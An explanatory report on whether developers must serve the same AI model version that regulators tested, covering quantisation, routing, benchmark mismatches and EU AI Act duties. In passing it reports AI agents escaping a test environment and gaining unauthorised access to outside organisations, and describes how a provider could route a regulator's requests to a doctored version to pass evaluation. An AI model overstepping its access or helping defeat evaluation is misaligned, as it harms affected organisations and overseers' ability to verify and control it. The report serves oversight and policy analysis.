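# Legal and contractual duties to serve the same AI model that regulators tested

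## What it means to serve the model that was tested

Governments, public institutes and private evaluators test large AI models before the public can use them. The testers look for dangerous capabilities, such as giving practical help with a biological weapon or with breaking into computer systems, and measure how reliably a model refuses harmful requests. Developers use the results when deciding whether to release a model and with what protections. The American developer Anthropic reports its tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in its *System Card* (2026), which lists outside testers' input among the grounds for the launch decision.

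A test result applies to one version of a model. Months later a different version may be answering users, because developers keep training their models, compress them to save money, rewrite their instructions and divide requests among several models. Nobody can say clearly whether a law, agreement or contract forbids this without first settling what counts as the same model. The *tested model* is the exact version that a regulator, institute or outside evaluator received, and the *served model* is the version that answers users' requests at a given moment.

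### What stands behind an answer

A language model is mostly a very large file of learned numbers, its *weights*, which determine the model's outputs together with the code that runs them. Training adjusts the weights over weeks or months, and developers save copies, called *checkpoints*, along the way. After the main training run, developers do *post-training*, which shapes the model's behaviour, such as its tone and which requests it refuses, and can add capabilities such as programming. A company therefore has many checkpoints of what it sells as one model. Anthropic's system card mentions one kind that is never released to the public, a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards, and says its test results come from the final checkpoints unless it notes otherwise.

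How a model behaves for users depends on both its weights and how the developer runs it. Developers often *quantise* a model, which means storing its weights at lower numerical precision so that it costs less to run. The *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. *Tools* are programs the model can operate, such as a web browser or an email client. *Safeguards* against harmful use are refusal training, which alters the weights, and filters and monitoring, which work outside them. Current models also write out reasoning before they answer, and the developer sets how much computation they can use for it. Longer reasoning generally gives better answers. A *routing* program may also send each request to one of several models.

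Product names don't reliably identify the model being served. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights but different safeguards. Their predecessor Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, used two models under one name. When its filters flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the answer.

### Two standards of sameness

The stricter comparison is *version identity*, which requires the served weights to match the tested weights bit for bit. Anyone who has both files can check this by comparing their *hashes*, short fingerprints that change if any bit of a file changes. Outsiders do not have the served file, so they have to rely on statistical tests of the model's answers or on attestation, a signed statement from secure hardware about which software and weights it is running.

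A toy model shows where version identity goes wrong. Suppose a model has four weights, 0.62, 0.38, 0.13 and 0.91, one for each of four warning signs that a request may contain. It adds up the weights of the signs it finds and refuses if the total exceeds 1.2. For a toy hash, write the weights as hundredths, multiply them by 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn, add the products and keep the last two digits:

62 + 76 + 39 + 364 = 541, so the hash is 41.

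Now quantise the model by rounding its weights to 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.9:

60 + 80 + 30 + 360 = 530, so the hash is 30.

The hashes differ, so the rounded model fails the version identity standard. But four signs can occur in only sixteen combinations, and the rounded model gives the same verdict as the original on all of them. The combination that comes closest to a different verdict is the first three signs together, which scores 1.13 before rounding and 1.1 after. The standard is too strict here because it rules out a change that affects nobody.

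Requiring the hash of the weights to match is also too loose. If a developer goes back to the original weights and gives the model an email account, the hash is still 41, but a request that used to produce a paragraph of text can now result in a sent message. Raising the refusal limit from 1.2 to 1.6 also leaves the hash at 41, because the limit is not one of the weights, yet the model now accepts three of the six combinations it used to refuse. A developer could detect these changes by also hashing the system prompt, the list of tools and the serving code, but then every bug fix would violate the standard.

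The alternative is *behavioural equivalence*, which means that the served model behaves like the tested one within a stated tolerance, whether or not the weights are identical. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, made this measurable by giving the same prompts to three small chat models and to quantised copies of them. A copy counted as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the change in its rate of harmful answers lay within 5 percentage points either way. Copies at 8 bits per weight rarely reproduced the original's text. In one of the two settings, only 8%, 35% and 7% of the three models' replies matched word for word. Yet the rate of harmful answers changed by about one percentage point at most, which is indistinguishable from no change.

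The results were less reassuring at 4 bits. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B passed the equivalence test, as scored by an automated judge, when the experimenter forced the first few words of a compliant reply. But on jailbreak prompts, which people write to get round a model's refusals, it complied 34.8% of the time, compared with 45.0% for the original. A 4-bit copy of another model, Qwen2.5-3B, produced harmful content more often after a forced start but showed no significant change on the jailbreaks. A second 4-bit format changed neither model's results. A copy is therefore only equivalent on a particular test, and a rule that uses this standard has to name the test and the margin. The direction of a change also matters, because more refusals aren't always an improvement. Llama's copy also refused more harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks.

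These models are small by commercial standards, with three to four billion weights each. The literature review in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) describes findings on ordinary quantisation and safety as mixed, and cites work in which larger models behaved more consistently across quantisation methods. Kaya's figures may therefore overstate the effect on a leading model.

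Companies already use something like the behavioural standard internally. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips, each needing its own optimisations. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* refers to "strict equivalence standards" across them, with the aim of giving answers of the same quality on every platform.

### Five changes after the test

A hypothetical case lets us apply each legal regime to the same facts. A developer gives an evaluator a checkpoint in January 2027 and releases exactly that checkpoint on 1 March. Over the next five months, it makes five changes but keeps the same product name. It announces none of the changes, and its website still links to the January test results.

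| Date in 2027 | Change | Does it alter the weights that answer? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 April | Post-training: three more weeks of training on programming tasks, with 2% of the computing used in the original run | Yes |
| 3 May | Quantisation: from 16 bits per weight to 4, on all servers | Yes |
| 1 June | System prompt and tools: an instruction to be brief, plus a web browser and the ability to run code | No |
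| 1 July | Computing budget: four times as much reasoning per answer by default | No |
| 2 August | Routing: a smaller model answers the 10% of requests that look easiest | Yes, for those requests |

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles, tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 model in December 2024. The preview scored 76% on a low computing budget and 88% on a high one, so the larger budget alone added twelve points. The o3 released to the public in April 2025 scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at its medium one. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model, tuned for chat and product use and run with less computing than the preview. Because these changes came together, nobody outside the company can say how much of the drop came from post-training and how much from the smaller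 budget.

Changing the system prompt can lower a model's performance, even though it looks like the most harmless change on the list. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its coding product, that capped text between tool uses at 25 words and most final answers at 100. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem. A broader set of evaluations then showed a 3% drop on one of them, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* also describes a budget change in the same product. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, then reversed the change on 7 April after users complained. Neither change affected the interface through which other companies use the models. The invented developer raises its reasoning budget instead, which matters more for safety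 because extra reasoning can bring out abilities that did not show up in the January test.

For routing, Fable 5 is the best-documented case. Anthropic reported that its filters diverted requests in fewer than 5% of sessions, and it promised to tell users each time. Independent testers still had trouble working out what they had measured. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* recounts that Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log and not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had written what. Vals AI, a testing firm, published two sets of scores. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. A rule might reasonably treat Anthropic, which diverted requests for safety and disclosed it, differently from the invented developer, which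 diverts them to save money and doesn't tell users.

### Three kinds of duty

An *identity duty* is an obligation to serve only the tested version. If "version" means the weights, the developer in the example breaks the duty in April and May, and again in August for a tenth of its traffic. The new tools and the larger budget would be lawful, although they may well add more danger than quantisation does. If "version" means behaviour within a tolerance, any or none of the five changes might break the duty, and the developer would need a new test to find out. An identity duty leaves little to judgement, but it blocks improvements too, including a repair to a safeguard that someone has just learned to defeat.

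A *change duty* is an obligation to reassess, report or seek approval when the model changes enough. Its reach depends mostly on how "enough" is defined. None of the five changes would meet a threshold of, say, a tenth of the computing used in the original training. The April training, the June tools and the July budget might meet a threshold based on new capabilities, but someone, usually the developer, would first have to notice the new capability.

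A *truthfulness duty* is an obligation not to mislead about what was tested or what is served. It permits all five changes. The developer could still breach it through its website, where a reader would naturally take the January results to describe the model on offer in August. An honest company can comply with very little effort. The duty does little about a company that publishes nothing, unless the rule treats silence as misleading. One text can impose more than one of these duties. For example, a promise to serve the tested version is also a statement that can turn out false.

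### Versions with fewer safeguards

The model that evaluators test is often never released, even on the first day. A filter that blocks every question about dangerous viruses also hides how much the model knows about them, so evaluators who want to measure capability ask for a version without the filter. Anthropic's system card reports that outside evaluators receive versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. Developers also frequently give the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation models with "reduced or removed safeguards", according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

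If the regulator tested a version without safeguards, a literal identity duty would require the developer to offer that version to the public, which the regulator would not want. A sensible rule has to specify which parts must stay the same or require tests of both versions. When the safeguards are outside the weights, as with the filters that separate Fable 5.1 from Mythos 5.1, a hash can still show that the tested and served models have the same weights. Harmlessness training changes the weights, so a version without it will not match the public version's hash, and the evaluator has to rely on the developer's word or training records to judge how closely the two are related.

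### Two documented mismatches

In April 2025 Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download, while a different version of Maverick held second place on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena called the entry "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. Meta had partly disclosed the difference in its launch announcement, also quoted on Willison's blog, which attributed the score to "an experimental chat version". When LMArena tested the downloadable model, it ranked 32nd, though The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), which reported the ranking, cautions that score differences on the leaderboard are often marginal. Meta's head of generative AI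 blamed the uneven quality that users noticed on unfinished implementations and denied training on test questions. Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. The episode shows that a large developer with a reputation at stake submitted one version for testing and released another, but not that any developer has done this to a regulator. The leaderboard measured which answers people like, whereas a developer facing a safety test would have an incentive to submit a version that looks more harmless. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* credits attentive testers with discovering the switch, which was unusually easy to detect because anyone could download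 the released weights and compare.

The leaderboard has since adopted a rule that a model scored before release must match the one released. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) had counted 27 private Meta variants tested before the Llama 4 launch and objected that nothing guaranteed a match between the listed version and the publicly available one. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed several other claims, including the size of the advantage from private testing, but not that one. The site is now called Arena, and its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a provider that wants a score before release to confirm in writing that the model is "identical" to the one it intends to release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can evaluate it again. The policy does not define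 "identical". An earlier Arena text, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let the provider choose a system prompt for the leaderboard without requiring the same one in the public product.

Anthropic's postmortem describes an unintended mismatch caused by three faults. On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change to how traffic was balanced made the error more frequent from 29 August, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A second fault, from 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, a bug in the software that translates code for Google's chips, sometimes discarded the most likely next word. The model names stayed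 the same, and the company traced the problems to infrastructure alone, so a hash of the weights would have matched throughout. Anthropic admits that its evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It says user complaints prompted the investigation in late August.

Checking a behavioural standard with the tests Anthropic was then running would probably not have revealed a change either. The postmortem covers the quality of answers and gives no figures on refusals or dangerous capabilities, so it doesn't show whether a safety test would have had different results in those weeks. The first fault had been affecting users for about three weeks before Anthropic opened its investigation, which matters for any duty that begins when the developer learns of a change. The company has since committed to running quality evaluations continuously on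 the systems that serve the public.

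## EU rules for general-purpose AI models

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It has separate rules for *general-purpose AI models*, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. These rules cover the large language models behind commercial chatbots once their developers offer them in the EU, wherever the developers are based. The Act contains no identity duty for such models, and no regulator has to test them before release. The developer, which the Act calls the *provider*, tests its own model and documents the results, and the European Commission can check afterwards. The Act does contain a change duty, but how strict it is depends largely on who decides whether a change matters.

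Article 53 applies to almost every provider. It requires technical documentation of the model, including how the provider trained and tested it and the evaluation results. The provider must keep this documentation up to date and give it to the authorities on request. It must also maintain a second set of documents for companies that build on the model. Article 55 adds duties for *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, the Act's class for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, individual arithmetic steps). Its provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Neither article distinguishes the version the provider evaluated from the version it serves.

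### What counts as the same model in law

In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), the European Commission interprets the word "model" broadly, because techniques such as quantisation, merging weights and distillation (training one model on another's outputs) make it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large *pre-training* run, the main training that gives the model its general abilities. Anything the provider does to the model after that, before or after release, is part of the same lifecycle and does not produce a new model.

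Under the EU rules, two very different sets of weights can legally count as the same model. Suppose a provider uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training, releases the result, and uses as much again for post-training over the next eighteen months. The Commission still treats this as one model, even if the provider has changed every weight and renamed the product. This broad reading prevents the provider from arguing that its duty to assess risks ended on release day. But it also lets the provider truthfully tell the Commission that it has assessed "the model" when the version it assessed is no longer in use.

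The reading also has an odd effect on deadlines. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies that later deadline throughout a model's lifecycle. Taken literally, this means a provider could release a much stronger update of an old model in late 2026 and still rely on the 2027 deadline, while a competitor that started from a new pre-training run could not.

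A different rule applies to a company that modifies someone else's model. It becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original, because it expects that much additional training to change a model significantly. For the model above, the threshold is about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company can't find out or estimate how much computing the original used, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The Commission expects few modifications to reach these thresholds at present.

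If the developer in the running example also spent 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on training, its April post-training used 2% of that, or 10²⁴ FLOP. An outsider doing the same post-training would reach about a seventeenth of the threshold. The threshold doesn't apply to the developer itself, because no amount of its own training makes the model a new one.

When a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's own service, it may be unclear which of them is the modifier. The Commission would decide case by case, and it suggests that control over the weights may be important. The Commission's guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

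### Measuring whether a modified model is new

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how much a model's behaviour has changed, as a better test than computing power for whether a modified model counts as new. Outside experts wrote the study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service, and it does not state the Commission's position.

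Their preferred measure uses a capability profile, which lists the levels a model reaches in four cognitive domains. The distance between two profiles is the sum of the absolute differences between their levels. If a model goes from 3, 4, 2 and 5 to 3, 5, 2 and 4, the distance is 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. The researchers chose this sum over the largest single difference because it adds up across successive changes, as long as the changes don't undo each other. This would be useful against a developer who makes many small changes, provided that someone compares each version with the original rather than with the previous version.

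The other measure compares answers question by question. It is called CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement, and comes from earlier work by Goel and colleagues. Both models take the same multiple-choice test, and the evaluator records the probability that each assigns to every option. Then

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the observed agreement. For each question, the evaluator multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds the products, then averages the sums over all questions. The term c_exp is the agreement to expect from two unrelated models that are equally good at the test:

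c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) × the average of 1/(number of options − 1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models assign to the correct option. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than between independent models, and −1 means perfect disagreement.

Take ten questions with four options each, and let each model put all its probability on one option. The original and the altered model both score eight out of ten. They are both right on seven questions, each is right alone on one, and on the last they choose the same wrong option. They agree on eight questions, so c_obs is 0.8. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or about 0.653. This gives

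κ = (0.8 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.42.

The two models have the same score but are far from interchangeable. Their capability profiles may still be identical if the questions on which they differ are equally difficult. Conversely, an altered model might give the same answers as the original up to a certain difficulty and then do much better on harder questions, so κ would stay high even though the profile changed.

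Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles because general-purpose models are defined by their breadth, and because CAPA depends heavily on the choice of questions. This is reasonable for deciding whether a model is new, but less reassuring for a safety regulator, who may care most about a narrow improvement, say in virology, that hardly changes a broad profile. The researchers also acknowledge that a model's tendencies, and with them its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same, and they leave measuring this to future work. A model that has become more likely to answer harmful requests could therefore be classed as unchanged.

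Testing every altered model is laborious, so the study also considers proxies: the money, computing or data used in an alteration, the variety of the data, and the strength of the alteration. Computing alone is a weak proxy because it misses quantisation, which in the study's comparison registers only on measures of strength, such as the number of bits that remain. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose, but did not run, experiments that would vary the strength systematically and measure how much the profile changes.

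They also decline to set a threshold for any of the measures, because they consider this a policy choice and lacked data on how many models each threshold would cover. The Commission therefore has a method for measuring behavioural change and a rule based on computing, but nothing yet connects them.

### Versions in the Code of Practice

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives much more detail. Providers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. According to the glossary, one model may have many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. For risk assessment, "model" generally means all the versions that together make up the risk. These include the most advanced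 versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use.

A signatory assesses a family of versions, rather than one tested version and one served version, and tries to establish how dangerous the family could become. Appendix 3 requires evaluators to draw out a model's full abilities, for instance by adjusting its computing budget, giving it tools or fine-tuning it. The tests must also match the tools and surrounding software that the signatory plans or is considering for the model. If they do, it is harmless for the public to get a weaker configuration than the evaluators had. The method fails when a later version is stronger than anything tested or has less effective safeguards.

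Signatories describe the model family in a *Model Report* to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. Measure 7.1(3) requires the report to describe the versions that are on the market, about to be placed on it, or in use, including how their risks and safeguards differ. The report must also contain the system prompt and compare test scores across versions. Under Measure 7.3, the signatory outlines how it intends to develop the model over the next six months. The AI Office should therefore know roughly which versions exist and what is planned, but only from written descriptions and test results. The chapter does not require signatories to submit hashes or keep a copy of the tested weights.

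Measure 3.5 comes closest to an outside check on what users get. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the version on the market that is most capable with respect to each systemic risk. Evaluators also receive that version's written reasoning, where available, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The signatory may not retaliate legally or technically against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally may not delay publication for more than 30 business days. Evaluators can therefore test a current version months after release. But they have no right to test the version that most people use, and because the signatory provides the access, they must take its word that the version they receive is the one on sale.

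Signatories need not give evaluators this access to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed, although they must still monitor it after release. Appendix 2 sets three conditions for this. The signatory must not foresee any materially different way for harm to occur. The model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. There must also be no known differences, such as in safeguards, that could foreseeably raise the risk materially. The comparison is between single versions, so a provider can compare a new version with its own earlier one.

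A quantised copy will often meet the benchmark condition, because rounding the weights seldom makes a model more capable. But lower benchmark scores don't establish that the copy's refusals still work. In Kaya's experiments, described earlier, one 4-bit copy produced harmful content more often than its original after a forced opening. A developer who had run only capability benchmarks would miss this difference in safeguards and could more easily conclude that the copy was similarly safe. The Code reduces this problem by also requiring that there be no other reasonable grounds to believe the risk has materially increased, but it does not prescribe a test of refusals for the comparison.

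### When a change requires a new assessment

Measure 7.6 of the Code requires a signatory to update its Model Report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined its case that the risks are acceptable. One listed example is a material change in what the model can do, tends to do or has access to. Samwald and colleagues say such a change could come from more post-training, new tools or a larger computing budget for answering requests. These causes closely resemble three of the developer's five changes in 2027.

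If the grounds for updating the report come from outside, such as an incident or a better testing method, the signatory must update it within a reasonable time of learning of them. If they come from a deliberate change to a model on the market, the signatory must complete a full risk assessment and the updated report before making the change available. A full assessment includes evaluations by independent outsiders, unless the model is similarly safe or the signatory has searched for suitable evaluators and found none. The signatory can reuse earlier results that still apply. For a material change, the Code therefore requires something quite close to testing the new version before serving it.

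Once an update to the report is confirmed, Measure 7.7 normally gives the signatory five business days to send it to the AI Office. The signatory may delay by up to 15 business days to get a model to market sooner, if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and receives an interim report. For a change released on Monday 5 April 2027, the full report could arrive as late as 26 April, three weeks after users got the new version. The change doesn't need the AI Office's approval in either case.

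A second rule covers slower changes. A signatory must send an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools and other resources have not changed since the last report, if the model is similarly safe for every identified risk, or if a more capable model will be on the market in less than a month. Older models often stay in service after a successor appears, but the six-month rule stops applying to a model once it is no longer among the provider's most capable.

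Everything in Measure 7.6 depends on the developer's prior judgement. The developer defines the level of risk it will accept, states in advance the conditions under which its case would no longer hold, and decides when in a model's life to run lighter, often automated, tests between full assessments. It also sets a safety margin, which must allow for capability improvements after the assessment, so a modest improvement may fall within the margin and trigger nothing. The developer then decides whether a particular change is material.

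The developer's discretion has limits. An outsider can later assess whether it had "reasonable grounds", and a company that doubled a model's ability to find software flaws would struggle to argue that it had none. The signatory must also document its key decisions so that it can show them to the AI Office on request. But the AI Office can question the developer's judgement only after learning of a change, and Measure 7.6 does not require a developer to report a change at the time if it considers the change immaterial.

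### Signatories, critics and providers outside the Code

By August 2025 the Code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. His counterpart at Google, Kent Walker, said Google would sign but worried that the Code could slow approvals and expose trade secrets.

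These complaints were about the Code as a whole, but they apply particularly to Measure 7.6. Under Appendix 3, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. If the developer in the example started a new round of tests on 5 April, it could not release the April training until 3 May, the day it planned to quantise the model. A company that changed its model every month and considered each change material would be testing almost constantly. It might save up improvements for a few large releases, or set a fairly high threshold for "material".

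The Code addresses much of this by limiting what a signatory has to repeat. A signatory can reuse results that still apply, cover several related models in one report and skip some steps for a similarly safe model. On the natural reading of the text, it can also repair a broken safeguard without waiting. Discovering the fault may undermine the signatory's case and require an update within a reasonable time, but the repair strengthens that case. Kaplan's objection is harder to dismiss on the wording alone, because Article 55 does not expressly require a provider to finish reassessing a change before releasing it. The Commission can point to the Act's recitals (the explanatory passages before its articles), which call for continuous assessment throughout the model's lifecycle. Finishing the assessment before releasing a risky change to the public is a sensible way to do that, though perhaps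 not the only way the Act allows.

Refusing to sign the Code frees a company from the promise to complete an assessment before a material change, but not from Articles 53 and 55. The European Commission expects non-signatories to explain how they comply by other means, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's. It also warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, and that it will typically need more detail from them about modifications throughout a model's lifecycle.

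The Commission focuses on whether signatories keep to the Code, and may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. To fine a provider that broke Measure 7.6, the Commission would have to show that the provider had also infringed the Act, most likely the duty in Article 55 to assess and reduce systemic risks. Under the Code, complying with its measures is not conclusive proof of complying with the Act.

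### The AI Office's powers and their use so far

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, as its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model to judge compliance when the information it has is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. Under Article 93 it can require a provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

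Article 101 lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose AI models. The Commission's *Article 101*, a page based on the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026, gives the maximum fine as 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives it as 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, ignores a measure under Article 93 or fails to give access to a model for an evaluation. It can also fine a provider for failing to answer a request for information, or for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information".

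That last ground is a duty to be truthful, and it is perhaps the most useful part of the article here. If the Commission asks which version a provider serves and whether it matches the version in the Model Report, a false answer can lead to a fine even if changing the model was lawful. The duty covers only what the provider tells the Commission, not an outdated test result on the provider's website.

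The European Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), date from 20 July, shortly before enforcement began. They took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. If there is a risk of serious damage and the Commission finds an infringement at first sight, it can take urgent interim measures before formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine and, if the conduct continued over time, the five years run from when it ended. The Commission can reopen a closed case if its decision relied on misleading information or if the systemic risks from the model change significantly.

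The Commission also depends on people who notice a change to report it. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes how companies that build products on a model can complain about infringements of Articles 53 to 55. Such a company might be the first to notice that the model behaves differently while its documentation has stayed the same. Whistleblowers have a separate reporting tool, and they could be the only people outside management who know that a provider supplied one version for testing and served another.

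As far as is publicly known, the Commission has so far used only its powers to request information. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models in the EU, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. He writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The Commission did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said some providers had not received a request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them.

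Two incidents in the summer of 2026 made the requests more urgent. An OpenAI agent, a model that acts on its own using tools, escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. Constantin (2026) could not independently confirm the report, but quoted Virkkunen in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* as saying that the AI Office's requests concerned security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. Answers about external evaluation could show the Commission which versions outsiders have tested.

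Constantin notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents, because the Act exempts research and the agents were in testing. The dispute also matters for the tested model, because evaluators usually receive a checkpoint before release. If everything before release is exempt research, a provider might refuse to answer questions about that checkpoint. The Commission's broad notion of a lifecycle is a good argument against such a refusal once a later version is on the market, because the checkpoint and the later version are then stages of one model.

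In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The same article mentions a report by the German news site heise that the Commission would not comment on which versions of models are available in the EU. The Commission may well know, since signatories have to describe their versions in confidential reports, but it does not help members of the public who want to compare the tested version with the served one.

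### Would an evaluation reveal a different version?

During an evaluation under Article 92, a provider could give the Commission a well-behaved version of its model while serving users a different one. Whether the Commission would find out depends on the kind of access it requests. If it only queries the model through an application programming interface (API), the connection that software uses to reach a model, it sees the model's answers but not its weights. The provider could recognise the Commission's account and send its requests to a special version.

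The procedural rules let the European Commission request access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, including every level of access that the provider's own employees have. With the weights from the evaluation and access to the servers, the Commission's experts could compare the hash of the evaluated weights file with that of the file on the servers. They could also check the system prompt, the filters and the routing program. The Commission may order the provider not to log the experts' access, which makes it harder for the provider to learn what they are testing. Even without logs, a program could still divert the Commission's requests.

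The procedural rules do not require a provider to certify that the version it supplies for evaluation is the one it serves. The Commission would have to ask for this, either as a condition of access or in a separate request for information. A careful official would name the exact version, because the Commission treats every stage of a model's lifecycle as the same model, and the meaning of a request for "the model" could therefore be disputed. A provider that secretly supplied a doctored version would still be in a weak legal position, since the rules forbid constraints on access that materially impede an appropriate evaluation, but proving the substitution would be harder than showing that it broke the rules.

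Even a perfect match between the inspected model and the one in service applies only to the day of the inspection. The provider may update the model the following week, and the procedural rules do not require it to notify the Commission. The rules do envisage providers sharing information in real time or close to it, using a method and for a period set by the Commission. The Commission could perhaps use this provision to receive a running record of the versions in service, although it governs how providers send information and does not create a new duty to produce it.

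The AI Office's small staff limits how many models it can check. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the evaluation unit at 36 people, and Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reports that 40 of the office's 140 employees work on AI safety. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the organisation Pour Demain calls the planned staff and budget inadequate. Teams of this size can inspect a few models thoroughly but can hardly follow every update by every provider, so for most changes the Commission will have to rely on what providers report.

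### The five changes under EU rules

In the running example, the developer offers its model in the EU and has signed the Code, and the model is classified as having systemic risk. The AI Office received the first Model Report on 1 March 2027.

| Change in 2027 | Still the same model? | Does Measure 7.6 name it? | Most likely duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 April: post-training | Yes | Yes | Full assessment before release, if material |
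| 3 May: quantisation | Yes | No | None before the six-monthly report, unless safeguards suffer |
| 1 June: system prompt and tools | Yes | Tools only | Full assessment before release, if material |
| 1 July: computing budget | Yes | Yes | Full assessment before release, if material |
| 2 August: routing to a smaller model | Depends on the smaller model's origin | No | Describe the version, or document a separate model |

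The April training is the simplest case. Three weeks of training on programming could improve a model's ability to attack computer systems, a risk that every signatory must assess. A prudent developer would run its lighter tests first and move to a full assessment if they showed a material gain. A less prudent one might conclude that the change was immaterial because it took only 2% of the computing used in the original training. Computing isn't an accepted measure of materiality under the Code, but the AI Office might not learn of the developer's conclusion until months later.

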